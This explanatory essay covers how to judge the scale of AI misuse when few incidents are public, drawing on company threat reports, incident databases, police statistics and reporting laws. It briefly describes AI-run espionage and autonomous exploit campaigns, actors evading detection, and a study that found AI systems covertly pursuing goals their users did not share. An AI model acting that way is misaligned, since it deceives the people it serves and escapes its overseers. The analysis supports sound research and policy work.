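# How to judge AI misuse when few incidents are known

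## What is known about AI misuse, and why it is hard to interpret

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm or break the law. Known cases include fraud with cloned voices, fake intimate images, covert propaganda, surveillance of dissidents and hacking into computer networks. If a chatbot gives a patient bad advice or a coding agent deletes the wrong files, that is an accident rather than misuse, because nobody intended the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classes such failures as malfunctions.

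People who misuse AI usually hide it, and often only the companies whose models they use can notice it. Public knowledge therefore relies heavily on the case studies these companies choose to publish, and there are only dozens of them. Governments, journalists and security staff have to use this material to judge how common misuse is and whether it is getting worse.

A company sees far more misuse than it describes publicly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. The company chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found for the case studies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), and warned that these cases "aren't typical misuse". Outsiders can't work out from these two publications what share of the known cases became public,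 because the periods only partly overlap and one operator may hold several accounts.

Suppose that 20 cases of some kind of misuse become public in a year. The total would be 40 if half of all such cases become public, and 2,000 if one in a hundred does. Studying the 20 public cases more closely would not show which total is right.

### Terms

An incident is one identifiable case of misuse, whether or not it caused the intended harm, so a fraud that a bank stops still counts. A threat actor is a person, group or state body that carries out or attempts misuse. The term comes from computer security and covers both lone amateurs and military intelligence services. A threat report is a publication in which a company describes misuse it has found, usually on its own systems.

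Two careful people can count incidents differently even when they use the same definition. Anthropic's September report groups several operators whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to one extortion collective, though they seemed to work with separate tools and routines. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The operators' activity could count as one incident, one per operator, or a couple of hundred if each affected customer is counted, and each choice would produce a different trend line.

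Uplift is the extra capability an actor gains, or the extra harm they do, by using AI instead of the best alternative without it. Anthropic uses the word in much the same sense and looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is hard to measure because the alternative never took place. A fraudster who writes scam emails with a chatbot is misusing AI, but the uplift may be close to zero if an old template would have fooled the same victims. A long list of incidents could involve less uplift than a single incident, so counting incidents doesn't measure uplift.

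A base rate is how often something happens in a relevant comparison group, regardless of the details of any one case. For example, a bank that wants to know whether AI played a part in a particular online fraud could start with the complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025. About 2.2% of them (22,364 of 1,008,597) referred to AI, according to the news site PPC Land. The bank would then raise or lower that estimate using evidence about this particular fraud. The starting point is uncertain because it measures how often complaints mention AI, and victims may not notice AI or may wrongly suspect it.

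### The public sources

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began publishing threat reports in February 2024. One of them, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that hid behind sham journalists and a sham think tank. Anthropic has published similar collections since March 2025. Companies like these can examine what users asked of their models and what the models did, which hardly anyone else can, but they see less of what happens elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different points in the same operation. Each company may therefore see only part of an operation and not know that the other parts exist.

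Google and Microsoft supply AI and also run large security teams, so they can investigate a case from the victim's side. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that organisations call in after a break-in. The November edition also covers misuse of tools that Google does not make. Microsoft's threat intelligence team has described North Korean actors using language models to research targets.

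Independent security firms report what they find on their customers' networks. One firm, CrowdStrike, counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. The figure covers attacks by actors who use AI, but AI may have played little part in some of those attacks.

Incident databases draw on published accounts, mostly news stories. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on them for much of its evidence on AI-generated fakes, and says that systematic measurement is lacking. The OECD's monthly count of reports involving AI-generated content has risen a great deal since 2021. Some of that rise may reflect growing press interest in AI rather than more misuse, and the count alone cannot show how much.

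Police and victim statistics cover many more cases in much less detail. The FBI's figures for 2025 were its first to count AI separately. Complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of over $893 million, about 4% of all losses in those figures. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau said its AI figures could be too low. A case is counted only if the victim recognises or suspects the use of AI and is willing to report it. Embarrassment keeps some people and institutions from reporting.

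Governments and international bodies also publish warnings and reviews. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about an open-source AI tool for security testing that attackers had used against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors since at least August. Such alerts can confirm that a practice is real and current, but they are written to help defenders, so they are a poor source for the total number of incidents.

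These sources are less independent than their number suggests. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches cited evidence of AI use by threat actors "as reported by the AI platforms themselves", according to the technology site TechInformed. Academic work often starts from the same documents. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, based much of their summary of criminal and state misuse on reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is reasonable, but an analyst who finds the same claim in a company report, an industry survey and a journal article may be reading three accounts of one observation. Happe and colleagues also remark that neutral statistics on the use of language models are scarce, which makes it hard to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

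### Two opposite errors

Few reports of AI misuse are some evidence that little misuse occurs, but they don't prove it. AI companies look for abuse and ban accounts by the hundred, and a serious search is more likely to turn up many cases if misuse is common. Large harms also tend to leave traces with victims, banks and insurers, even when the attacker's use of AI stays hidden. Criminals whose old methods still work have no pressing need for new ones.

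Jiwon Lim made a measured version of this case in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis written after April 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Lim argued that AI was mostly making existing methods of attack faster, cheaper and more accessible, and that attacks carried out mostly by AI on its own remained "largely aspirational". Anthropic had disclosed one such campaign in November 2025, but Lim considered it one of the first confirmed cases, not a sign that such attacks were common.

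The second half of that assessment soon became outdated. Happe and colleagues point to a ransomware operation documented in July 2026 as the first that a language model carried out entirely. In September, Anthropic reported that the way of working it had described the previous November had spread to every class of actor it investigated. In November, Google's analysts reported that they had, for the first time, seen threat actors automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws with no human involved (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Lim's point about methods has held up better, as Google's team also wrote that the intrusions worked the same way as before but that their speed and scale had changed.

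Autonomous attacks may really have been rare in the spring and then spread over the summer, or investigators may have become better at spotting them, or both. But the small number of confirmed cases in the spring was not enough to conclude that attacks were rare. That conclusion also required an estimate of how many cases investigators would have confirmed if attacks had been common.

Some misuse is hard to detect, but it would be the opposite error to treat a thin record as proof of skilful concealment. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated actors keep testing its safeguards and try to evade detection. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on private hardware leaves no records with an AI company. The known cases may over-represent careless and noisy operators, and more careful ones probably exist. Google's evidence for the fully automated attacks came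 from a server that the operator had left exposed, and its analysts noted that current attack tools give up stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch.

A lack of reports may mean that misuse is hidden, but we would also expect it if there were no misuse to report. Someone who takes many reports as a sign of a large threat, and few reports as a sign of a large, well-hidden one, cannot learn from the number of reports. American analysts reasoned somewhat like this about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Anthropic's September cases include an espionage operation that the company links to a known Russian state group, so at least some capable actors get caught. Anyone who believes that many others remain hidden needs to explain why those actors have not been caught too.

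In the invented example above, both mistakes involve assuming, without evidence, what share of cases becomes public. Concluding from 20 published cases that misuse is rare assumes a large share, perhaps half, while concluding that far more cases are hidden assumes one in a hundred or fewer. Either assumption might be right for some kind of misuse. The share is probably very different for voice-cloning fraud, where a victim loses money and may call the police, than for quiet espionage.

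### Intelligence analysis as a model

Government intelligence analysts have long worked on similar problems. Their subjects hide, some of them plant false information, and the evidence arrives in pieces from sources with their own interests. Analysts still have to give a judgement in time for it to be useful. In the United States, they follow written standards that grew out of two failures. Intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they then wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, after official inquiries into both failures.

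The act required someone to be responsible for making finished intelligence timely, objective, free of political considerations and properly sourced. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, turned this requirement into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's public summary, *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007, and the director approved revised versions in January 2015 and June 2023.

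ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets five standards for analysis: it must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine "tradecraft standards", which include describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty and considering alternative explanations. Much of this applies directly to judging AI misuse. For instance, analysts are expected to weigh a source's access, motivation and possible bias, and an AI company reporting on its own product has excellent access and an obvious commercial interest. However, the directive's existence is not evidence that analysts who follow it judge more accurately.

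The comparison with intelligence analysis is weakest on the standard that calls for using all available sources. ODNI expects analysts who find a gap in the evidence to work with intelligence collectors to try to close it. An outside analyst of AI misuse has no intercepted messages, no informants, and no access to the company's logs. The analyst can ask a company how many similar cases it left out, but the company need not answer, and on its *Threat Intelligence* page Anthropic promises only to share findings "when relevant". Some gaps will therefore remain however good the analysis is, and the judgement has to be wide enough to allow for them. The outsider does have one advantage over an intelligence officer, because all of the evidence is public and anyone who doubts the conclusion can check it against the same reports.

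## Asking a question that the evidence can answer

Nobody can answer "Is AI misuse a serious problem?" from case reports alone, because that question combines at least five others that need different evidence. Has a given kind of misuse ever happened? How often does it happen? Is it becoming more common? How much did AI contribute? What could happen next?

### What one confirmed case proves

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to do most of the work of breaking into other organisations' networks for espionage. If the evidence is sound, this one case is enough to show that such an attack has happened. It doesn't show that AI could carry out the whole attack, since *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) notes that humans directed the final removal of data.

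As evidence of frequency, the case shows only that this has happened at least once. We can learn more from a single case if it comes from a random sample. Suppose an investigator picks 20 break-ins at random and finds that AI ran one of them. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, which is a wide range but still rules a lot out. A company that publishes its most striking case has not drawn a random sample, so we can't calculate such a range from that case.

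Identifying a trend requires counts made in the same way for at least two periods. The first known case shows that a practice had begun by that date, but the practice may be much older.

The share of the work that AI did is not a measure of uplift. A well-staffed state agency might have run the November campaign by hand, only more slowly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) counts a higher chance of success, more attacks, or the ability to attack better-defended targets as uplift. One case could demonstrate the last of these if investigators knew what the attacker had failed to do before. They seldom know that, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own skill.

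A case shows what was possible with the models and defences of its time. Other people may copy it, but the case doesn't show how likely that is.

One source can support different answers to different questions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency also said that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So it judged that AI was adding speed and scale to attacks, but not new methods.

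### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Case reports are only one kind of evidence about misuse. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out three stages for judging how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. The analyst first has to choose the purpose, for instance by asking experts or looking at how people misused earlier technology. The framework can't reduce uncertainty about a misuse that nobody has thought of.

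The plausibility stage tests whether the system can do the harmful task even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users, and AI models can do some of this testing too. The testers may be company staff, outside contractors or people working under an independent overseer. Staff know the system best but may feel pressure to play down risks, while contractors bring other expertise but often have to sign non-disclosure agreements. One success settles the question, but testers may fail because they missed the instructions, tools or extra attempts that would have brought out the ability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

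At the performance stage, researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task. They use standard test questions, experiments, and estimates of what the system would add to the tools an attacker already has. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators and found that AI-written ones drew replies only a few percent less often than human-written ones. In another exercise, students used a chatbot to get information about dangerous pathogens. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers but did not test whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. Later uplift trials made that comparison, with less clear-cut results. Laboratory results may not carry over to real attackers, who might have a version of the model without safeguards.

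At the observed-use stage, Goldstein and Sastry want the analyst to establish what people actually use a model for, who they are and how often they do it. In their example, analysts who fear that terrorists will use a model to devise a chemical weapon may find that terrorists use it to plan logistics instead, or that a state is asking about chemicals. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring of their own systems, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from incident databases. Unlike the earlier stages, this one doesn't depend on guesses about what malicious people would want to do, which can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

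Selection effects are a serious weakness of observed use as evidence about AI misuse. Many cases probably go undetected, and if those differ systematically from the detected ones, conclusions drawn from the detected ones will be biased. Goldstein and Sastry cite research on cyber incident data which found that collecting more cases may not solve the problem. A company that mostly catches careless operators could double its list of cases and still learn little about careful ones. Goldstein and Sastry also noted in 2024 that no third party was verifying whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Even a complete record would have limits as a forecast, because intentions change and new systems can do things that old ones couldn't.

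The stages don't substitute for one another. A model may do well in tests of a harmful task that nobody has used it for.

### Separating harm from exposure

Goldstein and Sastry include frequency in their framework but don't say how to turn it into a question that can be answered by counting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template called SORT: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, the people or things at risk. O is the opportunity, whatever exposes them to the harm. R is the risk event to be counted, and T is the timeframe. They adapted SORT from a format doctors use to frame clinical questions.

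The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure, which is the denominator of the rate. Without it, a rising count could mean that each use of AI has become more harmful, that people are using AI more, or that people are reporting more incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is about chatbot failures, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse. They estimated the number of conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. That number rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, a factor of about 1.7, while the number of conversations in which users sought this support tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from about 60% to about a third. An analyst needs both the total and the share to see that total harm grew even though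 the average conversation became safer. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to all chatbots.

Exposure is harder to estimate for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported. For investment scams that use deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues could easily estimate how many US adults use the internet (about 249 million). But that number has barely changed since 2023, and nobody knows how many people scammers actually approached, which is the number that matters.

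### A worked example

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) states, "Malicious actors are using AI in ways that make them more dangerous." Part of the evidence is a risk score that Anthropic gave to 832 banned accounts. The score combines the actor's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. The figures describe those accounts and don't show whether more organisations came to harm.

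The general claim can be split into three questions that someone could, in principle, answer by counting.

| Question | Population | Period | AI involvement | Attempted or completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In how many reported attacks did AI do part of the attacking? | Cyberattacks described in public | 2025, and 2026 to 17 November | AI carried out steps itself, beyond giving advice or writing text | Both |
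| How many large financial firms lost data to such attacks? | Financial firms with 1,000 or more employees | Calendar years 2025 and 2026 | As above | Completed: the firm or an investigator confirmed the loss |
| How many break-ins would have failed without AI? | Break-ins that one incident-response firm investigated | Calendar year 2025 | Investigators judge that AI made the difference | Completed |

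*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of attacks with stated or credibly suspected AI use, has the data to answer the question about reported attacks. AI did part of the attacking in 13 of the 80 attacks listed for 2025 (16%) and in 79 of the 177 listed for 2026 up to 17 November (45%). According to the site, it counts published reports, which "is not the same as what happened".

There is no good public answer for large financial firms. Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer a similar question, with a looser rule for what counted as AI involvement, and concluded that the evidence didn't support an answer.

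Google's Mandiant has given a judgement about break-ins that would have failed without AI, but has not counted them. It found that attackers were using AI, but did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", because the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. That judgement predates the more autonomous attacks of 2026.

This evidence supports the conclusion that AI did more of the work in the attacks reported in 2026 than in those reported in 2025. It doesn't show whether victims suffered more harm as a result.

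### How a looser definition changes the count

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 attacks since 2023 if any AI assistance counts. The number falls to 92 if AI must have carried out attack steps itself, and to 25 if it must have run the attack on its own. It also depends on how strong the evidence must be, since the site grades 146 of the 289 as confirmed and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. Anthropic's counts vary just as much with the question. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used AI to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

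A much looser rule counts every attack by a group that uses AI. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups and wrote that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. One group accounted for 815 of the attacks, and all of them counted, whether or not AI played a part in each. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that security experts had ridiculed the paper, which MIT Sloan withdrew. In *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, Palmer (2026) likewise reported a near-doubling of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks", although CrowdStrike had counted attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries".

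In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a survey in which 84% of ransomware victims reported that attackers had used AI. That figure reflects what victims believed about their attackers, so it doesn't support the withdrawn 80%, which depended on which groups the researchers classed as AI users.

A definition can be so loose that AI no longer matters to the question. Mengesha and colleagues counted any use of AI in support of an attack, and then had to assume that practically every sophisticated attack on the financial sector qualified, so their question became one about cyberattacks in general.

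The count also depends heavily on whether it covers attempted or completed harm. Verizon's 2026 breach survey recorded 3,809 security incidents in finance and insurance, but only 1,300 confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party obtained data.

It is best to write these rules down before looking at the cases, so that the answer can't influence them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, did this with a written codebook and merged duplicate entries from three databases. Two language models applied the codebook. On a sample of 100 incidents, one of them scored 0.92 for agreement with a human coder, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A high score shows that different coders can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules suit the question.

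### Choosing a base rate

The comparison group for a base rate should resemble the case in the ways that most affect the answer. For cyberattacks, these include the type of attacker, the target, the method and the strength of the defences. A group that matches on everything will be too small to give a stable rate, so it is sensible to start with the narrowest group that has a reasonably large and consistent count. The result can then be checked against a wider group.

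The definitions used for the group must also match those in the question. A bank estimating the chance that AI was decisive in a break-in shouldn't start from the 84% in the victim survey. Data on some broad groups don't record AI use at all. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) describes an increase in the incidents businesses reported. That could help with a base rate for cyber incidents in general, but the fact that the increase coincided with AI advances doesn't show how many incidents involved AI.

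Breach counts for two reasonable comparison groups can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues found that Verizon's count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, while the count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The large-firm counts might be more relevant to an analyst at a large bank, but they leave out the sector's breaches at firms whose size Verizon didn't know, which numbered 648 in the first survey and 892 in the second. If large firms accounted for the same share of these breaches in both surveys, and that share was above about 27%, the large-firm count would have risen. Among breaches at firms of known size, the large-firm share was 42% in the first survey and 12% in the second, so the data don't show whether breaches at large firms rose or fell. The mix of organisations contributing data to Verizon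 also changes from year to year.

When groups disagree, the analyst should first check whether their definitions or data collection methods differ. If one group has a clear fault, the other deserves more weight. Otherwise the analyst should report both and use a range wide enough to cover them. Averaging the two changes here, a fall of 57% and a rise of 40%, would suggest a small decline that neither group shows. Mengesha and colleagues declined to name a direction for large firms, which was reasonable because so many of the breaches had no firm size recorded.

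## How an incident becomes public, and where cases drop out

A public count of AI misuse can include only the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record to someone who will report it. The report then has to be added to a database, which requires the case to fit the database's definition of an incident.

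Small differences at each stage multiply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fraud with angry, talkative victims has an 80% chance of passing each of six stages, while a quiet case of espionage has a 50% chance. About 26% of such frauds would reach the database, compared with fewer than 2% of the espionage cases.

Mengesha and colleagues designed their funnel for all AI harms, including accidents. In cases of deliberate misuse, the person responsible usually wants to hide what happened, and the AI company may notice it before any victim does.

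### What an AI company can see

Some cases never pass through a monitored system because the actor runs an open-weight model privately. Well-resourced groups do this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had the chatbot edit status reports on covert influence operations. The reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not observe what the operators did with those models, and it learned about their use only because this user asked ChatGPT for help with the reports.

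In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report to polish. It clearly described the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had polished the report by hand, OpenAI would have had a record of the refusal but no sign that the campaign went ahead. A company therefore can't tell from a refusal in its logs whether the actor gave up or went elsewhere.

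Other actors spread their work over several companies' models. One user, probably in Russia, wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and also seems to have made images with Google's Gemini. People may do this just because they prefer one model for text and another for images. Each company might then decide that the part it sees is harmless. If both companies instead published what they found, the same operation could be recorded twice.

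Even on a monitored system, someone has to flag misuse. Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI began investigating the Africa articles after a lead from Meta, which was dealing with the related Facebook pages. Several organisations have a chance to notice an operation that posts its output on social media, while at most one company has a chance to notice someone who uses a chatbot only for private research.

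Requests that look like ordinary work are hard to flag. A small group of accounts, probably in China, had ChatGPT draft emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI thought the emails resembled an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but conceded that some of the requests could plausibly have been for legitimate recruitment. Another network posed as law firms that could recover money lost to fraud. It most often asked ChatGPT for translations, a request that millions of honest users also make.

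An investigation can also stall for lack of evidence. OpenAI couldn't establish whether anyone had sent the consultation emails. In a romance scam run from Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. It published both cases with those caveats. A company that required proof of harm would have left them out, so two companies with the same evidence could publish different numbers of cases.

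### When the victim sees the harm but not the AI

Many cases come to light when a victim complains, but the victim has to recognise AI's role and often can't. A fluent scam message looks the same whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. Someone who sends money after a call from a cloned voice may think the caller was a good mimic. A company investigating a break-in can study what the intruder did on its network, but any AI prompts the intruder used are on the intruder's computer or with an AI company.

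Police can record a scam in full without anyone counting it as AI misuse. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings about a fake recovery service. OpenAI could connect the scam to ChatGPT because it could see the scammers' accounts.

Victims have some chance of spotting a fake video or a synthetic voice, because they see or hear the AI's output directly. They are much less likely to notice that an actor used AI to translate, choose targets or write software. Records based on victims' reports will therefore lean towards deepfakes and voice cloning, even if behind-the-scenes uses are more common.

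### Why detected cases stay unpublished

A company that has confirmed a case may still have good reasons to keep it private. Police may want the company to keep quiet while they pursue suspects. A published account could identify a victim, breach a contract or show other threat actors what the company can detect. Companies also have a commercial reason for silence, since few want to advertise that their product helped someone commit a crime. Outsiders seldom learn which reason applied, or even that there was a case. Governments also withhold cases. Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism-related incidents that are not made public for national security reasons.

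*Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that had supplied or used the AI, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Many of the incidents were malfunctions, all were already public, and US securities law asks companies to disclose what matters to investors, so this figure isn't a disclosure rate for misuse. It does suggest that the public record would be very thin if it depended on what companies tell their shareholders.

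Threat reports disclose more, but their editors choose which cases to include. OpenAI's February report has seven main case studies: four influence operations, one suspected intelligence approach and two scams. OpenAI also says it has taken down many scam operations from different parts of the world. The published cases probably reflect what OpenAI considered instructive more than what its investigators found most often.

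### What reporting laws require

A reporting law could require companies to disclose misuse. The laws in force in December 2026 add little to what the public knows about misuse, because they cover few cases and the reports go to officials.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who receives reports, and how soon | What others get to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models; duties for high-risk systems postponed | EU AI Office or national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish the reports |
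| California SB 53 | In force | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Anonymised summary, from January 2028 |

The two American laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January. Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", a term that excludes nearly all the misuse described so far.

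*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out the New York definition, which lawmakers brought closer to California's. It covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or after developers lose control of the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, and harm from a catastrophe itself. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A romance scam is far below that threshold. Based on what Anthropic has published, the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 probably wouldn't qualify either.

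Outsiders will learn little even about the incidents that qualify. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual summary, but it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's summary will have similar limits, although the state's new office may write rules requiring companies to publish more after an incident. California does let the public submit reports, so a victim or an outside researcher could tell the state about a case the developer missed.

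The European law covers more kinds of harm. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, will have to report them to national authorities. An amendment postponed this second duty to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), so for now the reporting duty mainly concerns general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the definition of a serious incident still excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and that nobody has to combine the reports or publish them.

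Officials may eventually know much more about serious incidents than outsiders do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asked companies to give the authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause. Public databases, by contrast, mostly hold high-level descriptions.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with a 72-hour deadline. Law firms disagree about when the law takes effect. Wilson Sonsini (2026) dates most provisions from January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the core duties, including incident reports, from January 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about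 serious incidents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. These would add cases and detail but would not give a reliable total. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites NASA's own warning that its reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. It also cites a public database of data breaches whose curators warn that legal requirements skew its contents. If a new law requires one industry to report, that industry will appear to have more incidents than others.

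### What the news and databases pick up

A published case can still be missing from the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to notice articles and send them in. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit incidents they happen to read about, so the database partly reflects what a small group reads.

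The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. This can produce separate entries for the same event when articles about it appear more than four days apart, and it can record general stories about a trend as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. Matching entries rose nearly tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

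A database can miss most incidents and count others several times. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That may be right for common harms, but the self-harm search shows why an analyst should remove duplicates before relying on the count as a lower bound.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public databases. It warns that the databases rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory sources and favour sudden, alarming events that leave a legal trail. Every account came through a third party such as a journalist or a litigant, never directly from a child. The same biases would make databases more likely to record a dramatic deepfake fraud in London than years of low-level harassment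 in a country that few English-speaking reporters cover.

Kumar and colleagues' registry shows how strongly the route to publication can affect a result. It holds 487 records of failures, attacks and security flaws involving AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. About 38% of the records involved actual harm. Of the 285 records that came from researchers who had found a flaw or demonstrated an attack, only 5 involved harm. The other 202 were real attacks or spontaneous failures, and 179 of those involved harm. If researchers had published fewer demonstrations, the share of records with harm would have been higher, even if agents were no more dangerous.

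A few prolific sources can have a similar effect. In the part of the registry that Kumar and colleagues analysed most closely, one website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Removing the ten largest sources raised the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues also left out 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting page. That rule is sensible, but it excludes any case whose evidence has gone offline.

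Some researchers try to find incidents without relying on the news. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for conversations in which an AI system seemed to be covertly pursuing goals its user didn't share. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 incidents in six months, many of them too technical to interest a newspaper. The method works because annoyed users like to post about what a model did. People who misuse a model on purpose don't have that motive, so the method is unlikely to find many of them.

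### Putting the stages together

Two probabilities can summarise most of this. Detection probability is the chance that someone able to recognise an incident as AI misuse notices it. Disclosure probability is the chance that somebody describes the incident in public once it has been detected. For each class of actor:

expected public cases = true cases × detection probability × disclosure probability

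The calculation has to be done separately for each class because the probabilities can differ so much. Every number in this example is invented.

| Class of actor | True operations | Detected | Published, of those detected | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 1,000 | 30% (300) | 2% | 6 |
| State | 20 | 10% (2) | 50% | 1 |

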